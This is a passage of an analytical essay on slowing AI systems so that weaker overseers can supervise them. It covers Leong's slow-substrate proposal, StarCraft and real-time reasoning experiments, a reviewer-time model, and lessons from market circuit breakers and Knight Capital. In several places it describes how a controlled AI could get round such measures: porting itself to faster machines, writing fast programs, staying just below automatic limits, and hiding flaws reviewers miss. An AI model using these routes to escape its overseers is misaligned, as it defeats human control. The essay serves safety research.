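Lester Leong proposed this in 2024 in the forum post *Slowed ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Leong took Bostrom's quality, speed and collective forms of superintelligence and treated them as factors to multiply:

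total intelligence = quality × speed × number of agents

If an AI's thinking is a hundred times better than a person's and its developers run one copy at a hundredth of human speed, the formula gives a total of 1, the same as for one person. Leong hoped that developers could get superintelligent ideas this way from a system they could still control. The post describes a hypothetical plant that takes 30 or 40 years to produce a theory as good as relativity, which took Einstein about ten. People would have decades to watch the theory develop.

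The formula is more plausible as a measure of output than of intelligence. If a dog's thinking is a hundredth as good as a person's, a dog running at 1,000 times normal speed scores 10, although nobody expects Vinge's fast dog to have human insights. A superintelligence slowed until it scores 1 could also be very unlike a person. It might have only one idea in a year, but an idea that no human could have had or can fully understand.

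Leong didn't want to rely on a lower clock rate, because whoever controls an ordinary computer can raise the rate again. The post suggests building the AI from components that are slow by nature, such as DNA, enzymes, oscillating chemical reactions, and membranes that control the movement of molecules. Such an AI would have a maximum speed that no setting could raise. To go faster, it would have to produce a version of itself for a different kind of machine. One reader thought slowing an ordinary computer would be easier, but agreed that having to change machines would be a large obstacle to an AI trying to take over.

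Running an AI on old computer chips might not slow it down enough. Leong pointed out that calculators from the 1960s can multiply faster than the best mental arithmetician, and that a more efficient design might one day get GPT-4's performance from 1980s hardware.

The plan has a weakness that Leong's post doesn't address. Because training on a slow material would be so difficult, Leong expected developers to begin training on modern hardware and transfer the AI later. A fast version would exist before the slow one, and unless the developers destroyed every copy of the fast version, somebody could go back to using it.

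Slow parts also don't guarantee a slow mind, because many can work at once, as the billions of slow neurons in a brain do. A flask of DNA can hold far more molecules than a brain has neurons, so an AI that used them in parallel might think much faster than the speed of a single reaction suggests. Nobody has run anything like a modern language model on these materials, so their speed limit is unknown.

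Leong also saw slowing as a way to modify *iterated amplification*, Christiano's proposal to have several copies of a weaker AI work together to help train a stronger one, and then repeat the process. Yudkowsky doubted that good behaviour in each copy would carry over to the whole group. Leong's version would give a weaker overseer a speed advantage instead of more copies to work with.

### The StarCraft test

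Leong told readers of the proposal that ordinary computers could at least test it, and later in 2024 tried this with the war game StarCraft II. Players collect minerals, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other, all in real time. Other researchers had made a text version for language models. Their software summarizes several moments of play in writing, covering the player's resources, units, buildings, research and work in progress, and anything known about the enemy. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reads the summary, assesses the situation and writes a list of orders. The game carries these out in sequence even if no new list has arrived, so a late reply doesn't leave the player completely idle.

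GPT-3.5 took 6.153 seconds on average to reply. Leong added a delay to each reply without changing the model. The opponent was the weakest of the game's built-in computer players, which follows fixed rules and ran at its usual speed. Leong recorded ten games at each setting.

| Slowdown | Average time per reply | Speed compared with normal | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.2 seconds | 1 | 10 of 10 |
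| 100% | 12.3 seconds | 1/2 | 10 of 10 |
| 200% | 18.5 seconds | 1/3 | 9 of 10 |
| 300% | 24.6 seconds | 1/4 | 7 of 10 |
| 400% | 30.8 seconds | 1/5 | 2 of 10 |
| 500% | 36.9 seconds | 1/6 | 0 of 10 |

Running GPT-3.5 at half speed made no visible difference, but at a sixth of its normal speed it lost every game. The fall from ten wins to none is much too large to be luck, though ten games per setting are too few to locate the drop precisely, because a player who really wins 75% of the time will win ten out of ten about once in 18 attempts.

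Leong chose such a weak opponent because GPT-3.5 had failed to win against a stronger one in real time. The makers of the text version had reported that GPT-3.5 won 11 of 20 games against a computer player rated "Hard", but their game paused until each reply arrived. When Leong repeated the match without the pauses, the win rate fell from about 50% to zero, even with no added delay.

One reason for the losses is that a slow player can give fewer orders. Leong's sample reply contains ten, and at that rate GPT-3.5 could give about 100 orders a minute at normal speed and 16 at one-sixth speed. Professionals make more than 300 actions a minute, according to Scientific American. The orders also go out of date. In one game it lost, GPT-3.5 noticed an attack by a small ground army and correctly concluded that it needed soldiers and buildings to train them in, but the attackers were already destroying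 its base.

Leong took this to mean that the model's decisions were good but late. The same record shows more than 12,000 unspent minerals and an army of only workers, so the model may also have planned badly long before the attack. A reader also found that the software sometimes blocked construction of a building for a reason that doesn't exist in the real game. This fault was present at every speed, so it probably doesn't explain the trend.

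The experiment supports Leong's conclusion that speed can decide a contest even against a much more intelligent player. But it tested fighting rather than oversight, since the computer opponent won by destroying the base and never had to judge whether GPT-3.5's plans were wise or honest. The StarCraft games did not include the closer test Leong had suggested, in which a weaker, faster model supervises a stronger, slower one on a task it couldn't supervise at equal speed.

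### Whether a slow player can learn

Gwern Branwen objected in the comments that the slowed model could have played better but didn't know how. A slow player would do better to build up its economy and rely on defences that fire without orders than to steer individual soldiers through a battle, as a fast player can. Nobody had trained GPT-3.5 to play at unusual speeds, so its results don't show how strong a slow player can be. Branwen compared the model to a chess program that plays without its queen and does badly partly because it has never trained in such positions.

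This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to use slowing for safety, because overseers who trusted such a test would think a slowed AI was weaker, and therefore safer, than it was. Branwen suggested training agents from scratch at many speeds on something much simpler, such as Pong.

Leong answered that the objection might apply to systems whose skill comes mainly from training, but not to future models that reason at length before acting. Such a model might infer that it was too slow and switch to a long-term strategy without practice. This could well be true, but it makes Branwen's warning more important, because a model that adapts to being slow is more capable when slowed than Leong's games suggest.

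A more recent experiment comes close to what Branwen wanted. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), Schneider, Schneider and colleagues trained copies of a small language model to play Snake and Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road. The game moved on each time the model had written a set number of tokens, whether or not the model had chosen a move. Cutting that number from 400 to 50 is equivalent to slowing the model eightfold.

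The copy trained on games that paused while it thought lost at least 97% of its score. Another copy practised under gradually increasing time pressure and saw new positions while it was still thinking. It lost only 18% on the tasks it had practised and 31% on new ones. In Snake at the highest pressure, practice in real time alone raised the score on familiar tasks from 0.02 to 0.55, and the full method raised it to 0.85. So in these simple games, Branwen was mostly right that slowed models do badly because they lack training. The slowdown still lowered scores, and nobody knows how much of the loss training would recover in a game as complicated as StarCraft.

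### AlphaStar's limit on actions

The best StarCraft evidence comes from AlphaStar, a system built by DeepMind, Google's AI company. In December 2018, its first version won five games against each of two professionals. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) concluded from recordings of the games that this version had probably won through speed.

AlphaStar's average speed understates how fast it played in battles. In one game it averaged 180 actions a minute, compared with 270 for the professional known as MaNa. Many of MaNa's fastest moments came early in the game, when he switched back and forth between groups of units without giving them new orders. AlphaStar was fastest in combat, where it reached almost 500 precise actions a minute or more over five seconds in each game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa couldn't confirm that any human had exceeded 400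 to 450 in combat, and found one who won with a peak of 215.

Capping an AI's average rate of action is a weak way to limit its speed, because the system can act slowly for most of the day and very quickly in the few seconds that matter.

DeepMind put tighter limits on the 2019 version. A diagram in *RL for starcraft* shows a maximum of about 22 actions per five seconds, or about 264 a minute, although Korzekwa may have counted actions differently. It also shows a requested delay of about a fifth of a second, on top of processing delays. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, AlphaStar's peak action rates were now well below those of humans, and a professional player approved the restrictions.

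DeepMind (2019) reported that AlphaStar still ranked above 99.8% of active players and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three of the game's species. It could not beat the very best players, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*.

AlphaStar learned to play under its limits, so it is a better guide than GPT-3.5 to what a restricted player can achieve. But those limits held it to roughly human pace, so it does not show that an AI running far slower than people could beat them. The limits also restricted only its actions, not its thinking. An AI limited this way is more like Vinge's prisoner, who can send few messages but has a long time to prepare each one.

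### Slow planners with fast helpers

A slowed AI might also get help from something faster. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared a planner, which reasons at length, with a quick agent that always answers before the game's next step. It tested them on three games (Snake, a road-crossing game and a game about cooking with a partner). When each game advanced every 4,000 tokens instead of every 32,000, another eightfold slowdown of the AI relative to the game, the planner's average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05. The quick agent's score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

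Wen and colleagues then let the planner keep reasoning while a quick model chose each move from the planner's unfinished reasoning and the latest position. The pair's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 under the same increase in time pressure, and from 0.88 to 0.50 as the games became harder.

They also tried having the planner write a short program to play for it. This helped in the road-crossing game, where a simple rule works well, but in the other two games it did worse than choosing moves directly.

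Any plan to slow an AI has a loophole, because slowing the AI does not slow the software it writes. An AI that had one useful thought a week could use it to write a program that makes thousands of decisions a second. Its overseers would have a week to study the program before the AI's next useful thought, but once they ran it, the program would be much faster than they are.

### Whether time can replace ability

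Slowing an AI gives its overseers more time to examine each action. If extra time could always make up for lower ability, any overseer could supervise any AI that ran slowly enough.

An older result from board games is encouraging. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained AI players for Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. A player with less training could match one with more by computing for longer at each move. A tenfold increase in training replaced roughly a fifteenfold increase in computing during play. At that rate, a player with a hundredth of the training would need about 225 times as much computing during play to perform equally well.

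However, Hex is unusually well suited to benefit from extra time. The rules are fixed and simple, it is always clear who has won, and a player who examined every possible continuation would be certain to find the best move. By contrast, someone reviewing an AI's plan for a new drug has no complete list of possibilities to work through.

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models at low and high reasoning effort on 50 games and web tasks, such as winning an auction or reserving a seat. At higher effort, a model writes more reasoning before it acts. When the tasks paused while the model reasoned, higher effort helped all six. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 42% to 58%, and Claude Opus 5's from 62% to 70%.

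A substantial increase in thinking improved the results, but GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort still did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 at low effort. An overseer might be able to think for a thousand times longer, which is a much bigger change than one step up in reasoning effort, so the result doesn't rule out that more time could close such a gap.

When the environment kept running while the models thought, Claude Opus 5 at high effort succeeded on only 14% of tasks, and higher effort cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 16% to 8%. In the board game Gomoku, with ten seconds allowed per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 12.5 seconds rechecking coordinates and ran out of time on its first move. Tang and colleagues also ran a version in which the clock advanced with each token instead of each second. In that version, higher effort lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate but raised Kimi K3's from 24% to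 36%.

Tang and colleagues also gave the tasks to 27 people. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the AI agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. People won 72% of the time, and the best agent won 32% of the time. On the web tasks, the best agent succeeded 52% of the time and people only 7%, which Tang and colleagues think may be because people needed more time to understand the unfamiliar rules. So an AI can be slower than a person at reacting but faster at reading, and a single speed setting won't give overseers the same advantage in both. Overseers who already react faster than an AI might still have to slow it a lot to read everything it writes.

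In 2026 Leong made the much stronger claim that a weaker but fast enough overseer could supervise any system, however intelligent. None of these experiments comes close to testing that claim.

### Thoughts per day and thoughts per answer

Suppose an AI puts *T* subjective hours of thought into each answer. At speed factor *s*, it produces an answer every *T*/*s* hours of clock time. If its overseers slow it from *s* = 1 to *s* = 0.1, they have ten times as long to review each answer, but the AI still puts *T* hours of thought into each one, so any mistake or deception is just as subtle as before.

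How much the extra time helps depends on the reviewer. Let *q* be the share of flaws that a reviewer would find with unlimited time, *t* the hours available for each answer, and *τ* a measure of how long the reviewer takes to find a flaw. A simple model is

share of flaws found = *q* × (1 − *e*^(−*t*/*τ*))

The table uses invented figures, with *τ* set to ten hours.

| Speed of the AI | Time for each answer | Reviewer who could find 90% | Reviewer who could find 10% |
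|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 hour | 9% | 1% |
| A tenth | 10 hours | 57% | 6% |
| A hundredth | 100 hours | 90% | 10% |

Slowing the AI turns the nearly useless first reviewer into a good one. The second reviewer still misses nine flaws in ten after a hundredfold slowdown, because that reviewer can't recognise most of the flaws. The slowdown would still make the world somewhat safer, since the AI would give a hundredth as many answers and so make fewer mistakes each day. But if a single bad answer could cause a catastrophe, fewer bad answers might only postpone it.

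Extra time sometimes helps reviewers who will never understand an answer, because they can test it. Doctors can run a trial of a drug without knowing how it works, and if an AI proposed only one drug a year, they could finish each trial before the next proposal arrived. Testing is less useful against an AI that hides a harmful side effect, since the reviewers would have to guess what to test for.

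Slowing an AI is most useful when the danger is that it will act before people can respond. If the AI needs an hour rather than a second to break into each computer on a network, an administrator may have time to disconnect the rest. The administrator has to notice the break-in but doesn't need to understand how the AI did it.

### The temptation to speed up again

When an owner slows an AI, they lose most of the work it could have done, and rivals needn't slow theirs. *Superintelligence 13*, part of the reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, suggests that stunting and similar methods mostly stall a superintelligence, so that one with less careful developers overtakes it. The guide compares this to slowing down AI research, which can help for a while if people use the time to find a better solution.

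Developers may also lose patience with their own safeguards. Bostrom recommends *tripwires*, automatic tests that shut an AI down if it does something suspicious. IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, warns in a summary of his chapter that developers might undermine these tests if the tests kept interrupting progress. A speed limit would interrupt progress all the time. Leong's slow materials would stop an impatient engineer from speeding up the AI by changing a setting, but they wouldn't stop an owner from running the original fast version if they had kept it, or affect a competitor who had never slowed their AI down.

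When reporting the StarCraft results, Leong accepted that slow computers alone could not control a superintelligence, because it would eventually find a way onto faster ones. The hope was that slow computers would let weaker overseers supervise it effectively for a limited time.

Even a speed limit that everyone obeyed might need regular revision. Customers want agents that can win an auction or book a seat before it sells out, which gives developers a reason to train AI to cope with time pressure. Schneider and colleagues' training method for this would also make a deliberately slowed AI more capable, so a speed that was safe for one model could be too fast for the next.

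## Automated trading: what pauses and delays have achieved

Financial exchanges have been slowing fast machines for longer than anyone else. Trading programs can react to news in millionths of a second, far faster than the people responsible for them. Since 1988, US exchanges have had rules that halt trading when prices fall too far, and some exchanges later added much shorter pauses and delays. Several of these measures seem to have worked, though mostly against dangers that people had foreseen.

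### The flash crash and the five-second pause

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash, and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes their joint report. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares.

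The program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. It therefore sold faster when trading increased, even if panic was driving the trading. In 13 minutes it sold about 35,000 contracts. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly all day, bought some of them at first, but they avoid holding much at once. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined holdings of these firms and the market's other middlemen never exceeded 6,000 contracts. By 2:45:28 the outstanding offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

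At that moment a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in E-minis for five seconds. The safeguard takes effect when a chain of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level, would move the E-mini price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not match buyers with sellers. It then held an auction to set a new starting price, as it does every morning. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back where it had started.

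CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with bringing in the orders that led to the recovery. The company has an obvious interest in this explanation, but the stock market is a useful comparison. A chart in the company's testimony shows futures and shares falling together until the pause, when futures stopped falling while shares, which had no such safeguard, kept falling steeply. In the 20 minutes after 2:40, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels, and a few shares sold for a cent. This is decent evidence that the pause helped, though futures might have been about to recover anyway because so much selling had already been done.

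The five-second pause gave buyers time to arrive, and many of those buyers were probably programs too. Nobody had to work out why the market was collapsing, which a person could not have done in five seconds.

CME has used similar pauses since. In December 2018, according to investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018), it imposed several ten-second pauses as futures fell. During the pauses, it accepted orders with a specified price but rejected orders for immediate execution. This disrupted programs that were splitting a large order into smaller ones, so the pauses also harmed traders who had done nothing wrong.

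### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years after the flash crash, one brokerage lost control of its own software, and no automatic pause stopped it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. In July 2012 it installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The same setting that had once switched on Power Peg now activated the new code.

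Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until the whole order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed shares and had not retested the rest. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server began sending orders and did not stop when the customers' orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million.

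The staff had some time to prevent this. From 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's system sent a group of employees 97 emails containing "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff didn't usually read them. Slowing the market tenfold would not have helped if the staff still weren't reading the emails.

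Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. They couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account held positions from several sources and the monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy. They searched for the fault while the system was still connected to the market. One attempted fix, removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, activated Power Peg on those servers too.

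A simple automatic limit would have stopped the trading much sooner. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so the account would have reached its limit in about a second. Knight could also have compared the number of shares leaving the system with the number customers had asked for, and neither check requires anyone to understand the fault.

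### Why late corrections make things worse

Knight's staff applied the wrong remedy, but even the right one can do harm if it comes too late. In Sandberg's example, a person steering a boat reacts too slowly, so each turn of the rudder comes after the boat has already begun to swing back, and the boat sways from side to side. Sandberg calls a difference in speed between a process and whoever controls it a *cybernetic gap*.

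A standard equation from control theory shows when this becomes dangerous. Let *x* be the error, meaning how far the process is from where the overseer wants it. The overseer pushes against the error, but sees it only after a delay τ (tau), which includes the time needed to observe, decide and act:

*x*′(*t*) = −*k* × *x*(*t* − τ)

The left side is the rate at which the error is changing now. The right side is a correction based on the error τ seconds ago, and *k* is the strength of that correction per second. The error dies away only if *k*τ is less than π/2, or about 1.57.

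At this limit, the error swings for ever at the same size, as *x*(*t*) = cos(ω*t*). Its rate of change is −ω sin(ω*t*), and the delayed push is −*k* cos(ω*t* − ωτ). The two are equal when ω = *k* and ωτ = π/2, because a cosine delayed by a quarter of a cycle is a sine, so the limit is *k*τ = π/2. The swings grow if the delay is longer or the push is stronger.

Suppose *k* is 0.1 per second and the overseer's delay is five seconds, so *k*τ is 0.5. If the error starts at a steady 1, it falls to zero in about 14 seconds, overshoots by about 4% and then settles. If the process runs ten times faster, each correction changes it ten times as much per second, so *k* becomes 1, but the overseer still needs five seconds. After six seconds the error is 4.5 in the opposite direction, and after 14 seconds it is almost 17 in the original direction. The swings grow because the process now changes too much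 in the five seconds before the overseer's correction takes effect.

| Situation | *k* (per second) | Delay τ | *k*τ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original process | 0.1 | 5 seconds | 0.5 | Settles |
| Process ten times faster | 1 | 5 seconds | 5 | Swings grow |
| Process and overseer both ten times faster | 1 | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 | Settles ten times sooner |

The overseer of the faster process could regain control by reacting within about 1.5 seconds. If that is impossible, they could make corrections less than a third as strong, but would then take longer to correct the error. A pause is often better than either, because if the process stops while the overseer examines it, the error will not have changed by the time they act, however slow they are.

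The equation assumes that the overseer can measure the error and knows which way to adjust the process, and that the process does nothing to avoid correction.

### Circuit breakers

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move by a set amount. US exchanges introduced the first ones after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% in a day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by exchanges and trading firms, describes how the rules changed over the following decades.

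The exchanges had trouble choosing a threshold. Their breakers first halted trading in October 1997, when the Dow was down 4.5%, a fall it had matched on 11 earlier days since 1945. When trading resumed half an hour later, prices fell further, and within 24 minutes a second breaker closed the market for the day. The exchanges decided the first threshold was too low and raised it to 10%. In the flash crash the Dow fell about 9%, so trading in shares continued. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because that breaker switched off at 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the fund began selling.

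Today, trading in shares halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The first two halts can now happen as late as 3:25 p.m.

The 7% breaker halted the market four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, including one second after the market opened on 16 March. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market and did no harm. Prices varied less from second to second after trading resumed, and all the S&P 500 stocks reopened within 15 minutes of each halt ending. The index was later down more than 7% on all four days, and as much as 12% on 16 March, but the halts were meant to keep trading orderly, not to hold prices up.

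The group included firms that trade under these rules, and it could not observe the same days without halts. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, is less impressed. Chen told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that he saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working before the March halts, and that it would probably have been fine without them. Even if the halts did no harm, that doesn't show they were needed.

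Breakers can also cause some of the selling they are supposed to stop. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives this "magnet effect" from a mathematical model of a market. In the model, some investors who expect a halt sell early because they fear being unable to sell while bad news arrives. Their selling pushes prices closer to the threshold and makes a halt more likely. The paper also examines E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 and finds that prices became more volatile, and large falls more likely, as the market approached a breaker. But prices tend to become more volatile in any steep fall, so it is hard to tell how much of this the breaker caused.

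The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect in March 2020. On all four days with a halt, the index kept falling past 7% when trading resumed but never reached 13%, so neither threshold seemed to draw the index toward it. A few days in one extraordinary month are weak evidence either way. Chen and colleagues used seven years of data, which is stronger evidence even though it can't fully isolate the cause.

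China had a much worse experience. Its breaker, introduced in January 2016 with a 5% threshold, was abolished after triggering on two of its first four days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) suggests that a market-wide breaker and price limits on individual stocks can reinforce each other. In a small group of stocks that reached their price ceilings during a market collapse, the pull of those ceilings grew sixfold, by one measure, when the market index came within 3% of the breaker.

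Chen advises setting wider thresholds in markets where prices normally move a lot. Chen would also prefer regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading, since a large fall in price may just reflect bad news. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* likewise found, in a mathematical model, that a halt triggered by volatility had milder side effects than one triggered by price.

### What a breaker cannot see

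A breaker can respond only to the quantity it measures. Sandberg warns that it may stop the events its designers described and let through anything else, "creating a false sense of security". The market-wide breaker missed the flash crash, which was a serious problem, and if Chen is right, the halts of March 2020 were false alarms.

The measurement used to trigger a pause is sometimes wrong. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces an SEC analysis of 24 August 2015, when many shares opened late after a sharp fall. The official S&P 500 index used the previous day's prices for shares that hadn't yet traded, so it probably understated the fall. The index never reached the 7% threshold for a pause and the market stayed open, although shares in six of 41 very large companies had fallen more than 20% soon after they opened.

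Regulators responded to the flash crash with circuit breakers for individual stocks. Exchanges had to stop trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). These breakers would be a poor defence against a fault like Knight's. The SEC counted 37 stocks whose prices moved more than 10% while Knight did over half the trading. Knight was also losing control in most of the other 117 stocks, but their prices probably didn't move enough to trigger a breaker.

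Knight had also made this mistake on a smaller scale. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used leftover test data to make real offers, and the firm lost almost $7.5 million. Knight added checks against that particular error but didn't ask whether some other system might send wrong orders, and the SEC criticised it for guarding only against an exact repeat.

### Speed bumps and batch auctions

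Circuit breakers deal with rare emergencies. Other proposals would change the speed of ordinary trading, in which firms race to exploit price differences that last a few microseconds.

Suppose a trader is offering shares at $100 on one exchange when news elsewhere raises their value to $101. The trader rushes to cancel the offer, while other firms rush to accept it. Whichever message arrives first decides who gains the dollar. Records of completed trades show only the winner, so *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used messages sent to the London Stock Exchange, including those that failed. The data covered 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

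Firms raced to trade a large company's shares about once a minute. A typical race lasted between five and ten millionths of a second, and races made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the races worked like a 0.005% tax on trading, or about 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. They put the total across the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year.

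One remedy is a fixed delay, or *speed bump*. The US exchange IEX passes incoming orders through a long coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. IEX's own computers can update the prices of certain orders without the delay, to keep up with the wider market. The delay is at least 35 times as long as a typical London race, so the exchange can usually correct an outdated price before a fast trader's order gets through. If the delay applied to everything equally, the same firm would still win each race, 350 microseconds later.

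A speed bump therefore works by changing traders' relative speed, so its effect depends on who is exempt. If an exchange let professional dealers cancel their offers without delay, they could withdraw them whenever they saw a large buyer, such as a pension fund, active on another exchange. The fund might then be unable to buy the shares it wanted. A speed bump on one exchange also does not affect the races on others.

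In 2015, Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a more thorough remedy called *frequent batch auctions*. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at one price. In the example above, the trader would have until the end of the interval to cancel the offer. If the trader didn't, the other firms would have to compete by offering a better price. Being five microseconds faster would help only if the news arrived in the last five microseconds of the interval, which would happen about one time in 20,000.

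Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending the races would cut the part of trading costs that comes from the gap between buying and selling prices by 17%. They based this estimate on trading under the old rules, and firms might behave differently under new ones. Auctions themselves are well tested, though, since exchanges already use them to open trading each day and to restart it after a halt.

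Neither remedy gives people more time to think, because a tenth of a second is shorter than human reaction time. They also wouldn't do much against a crash. The fund's program in 2010 took 13 minutes to sell 35,000 contracts, and Knight's servers traded for 45 minutes. Both could have kept trading through a speed bump or a series of auctions.

### What carries over to systems that think

Pausing works well on an exchange partly because all orders pass through one place. Every E-mini trade takes place on a single CME platform, so CME can stop them all at once. Stopping several exchanges together is harder. In March 2020 the stock exchanges halted automatically, but CME staff stopped the futures by hand after hearing about the halt on a conference call. They took about a minute, during which traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts. An AI system that can send emails, run programs and hire people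 has many more ways to act than a trading program, and blocking one may leave the others open.

Exchanges can also watch a price, a single number that changes at once when something goes wrong and usually means much the same thing from one day to the next. No such number shows whether an AI's research plan is honest. Overseers can measure simpler quantities, such as how much money a system spends or how many files it deletes, and an automatic limit on those could prevent a disaster like Knight's. But a system that understood the limit might stay just below it, or do as much as possible before reaching it, much as investors sell before a halt.

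A short wait does a market very little harm. A halt stops every trader, so nobody gains on anyone else, whereas a slowed AI in StarCraft loses because its opponent keeps playing. A waiting period for AI development would have the same problem unless it bound all the competitors. Even in markets, a long enough halt is harmful. In November 2025 a cooling failure at a data centre stopped trading at CME for hours, and Rigzone's *CME Futures Outage Disrupts Trading* (2025) reported disruption to markets in shares, currencies, bonds and commodities.

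Exchanges can also often undo mistakes. After the halts of March 2020, they cancelled about 5,000 options trades that had gone through too late. Nobody can undo the publication of a dangerous recipe, so a circuit breaker that reacts a minute late is much less useful against an AI that might publish one.

A pause also doesn't settle what overseers should want. Sandberg distinguishes the cybernetic gap from an *ethical gap*, between the speed of computation and the speed at which people can decide what its goals should be. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which leaves just enough time for a telephone call, but only about five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. Faster computers could track the missile more accurately, but they wouldn't give either government longer to decide whether to retaliate. In a market, nearly everyone agrees that the goal is orderly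 trading at sensible prices, and a five-second pause can be enough to restore it. People deciding whether an AI should carry out a plan may need weeks of discussion, and they can't start deciding until somebody has understood the plan.

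## What speed costs in today's language models

AI companies publish prices for different speeds, and these prices are the best evidence so far of what it costs to make a machine think faster.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it calculates how probable every token in its vocabulary is, given the text so far, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The calculation depends on the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, so running the same weights faster or slower doesn't change the distribution of answers.

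A language model doesn't make more mistakes when it runs on a faster computer, unlike a person who hurries. Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the instructions for a faster and more expensive version of the company's service, describes that version as the same model with the same quality. Two other ways of getting answers sooner do change the answers. A customer can choose a lower reasoning effort, and a provider can round the model's weights to fewer digits, which makes them faster to process but slightly alters the model.

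A language model also has no clock. Its only information about how much time has passed comes from its input, such as the date on an email. If a provider paused it for a week in the middle of a sentence, the rest of the sentence would be the same.

### Tokens as a measure of thinking

Calculating a model's speed factor requires an estimate of how fast humans think. Jacob Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), an essay forecasting the language models of 2030, uses 380 words a minute, or about 8.4 tokens a second. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship until mid-November 2026, writes about 47 tokens a second at standard speed, according to the *GPT-6 Astra* page of Vercel, which passes customers' requests on to many models. The model's speed factor is therefore about 5.6. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports a similar speed, 53 tokens a second, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

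These speed factors are rough, because a token is not a fixed amount of thought. Models divide text differently, and Build Fast with AI's *Claude Opus 4.7 Fast Mode Guide* reports that Claude Opus 4.7's new method can produce 35% more tokens from the same text. In that case, the model would have to write 35% more tokens a second to match its predecessor's speed. The amount of calculation behind each token also varies. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. A model may also write a thousand tokens to check something that a person sees at a glance.

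*Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) treats tokens as economic units because they determine what a request costs, how long it takes and how much hardware it uses. Tokens measure these quantities more reliably than they measure subjective time.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* explains that a model processes all the tokens of its input in parallel but generates its output one token at a time. A model may therefore read in seconds a report that would take it many minutes to write, and limiting its writing speed would not slow its reading.

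### Why writing takes time

For every new token, the processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory again. Suppose a model uses 100 gigabytes of weights per token and runs on eight Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can fetch 3.35 terabytes a second. Together the chips can fetch 26.8 terabytes a second, so without further tricks each user can get at most about 270 tokens a second. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, assumes that chips reach only three quarters of their advertised fetching speed, which would lower the limit to about 200.

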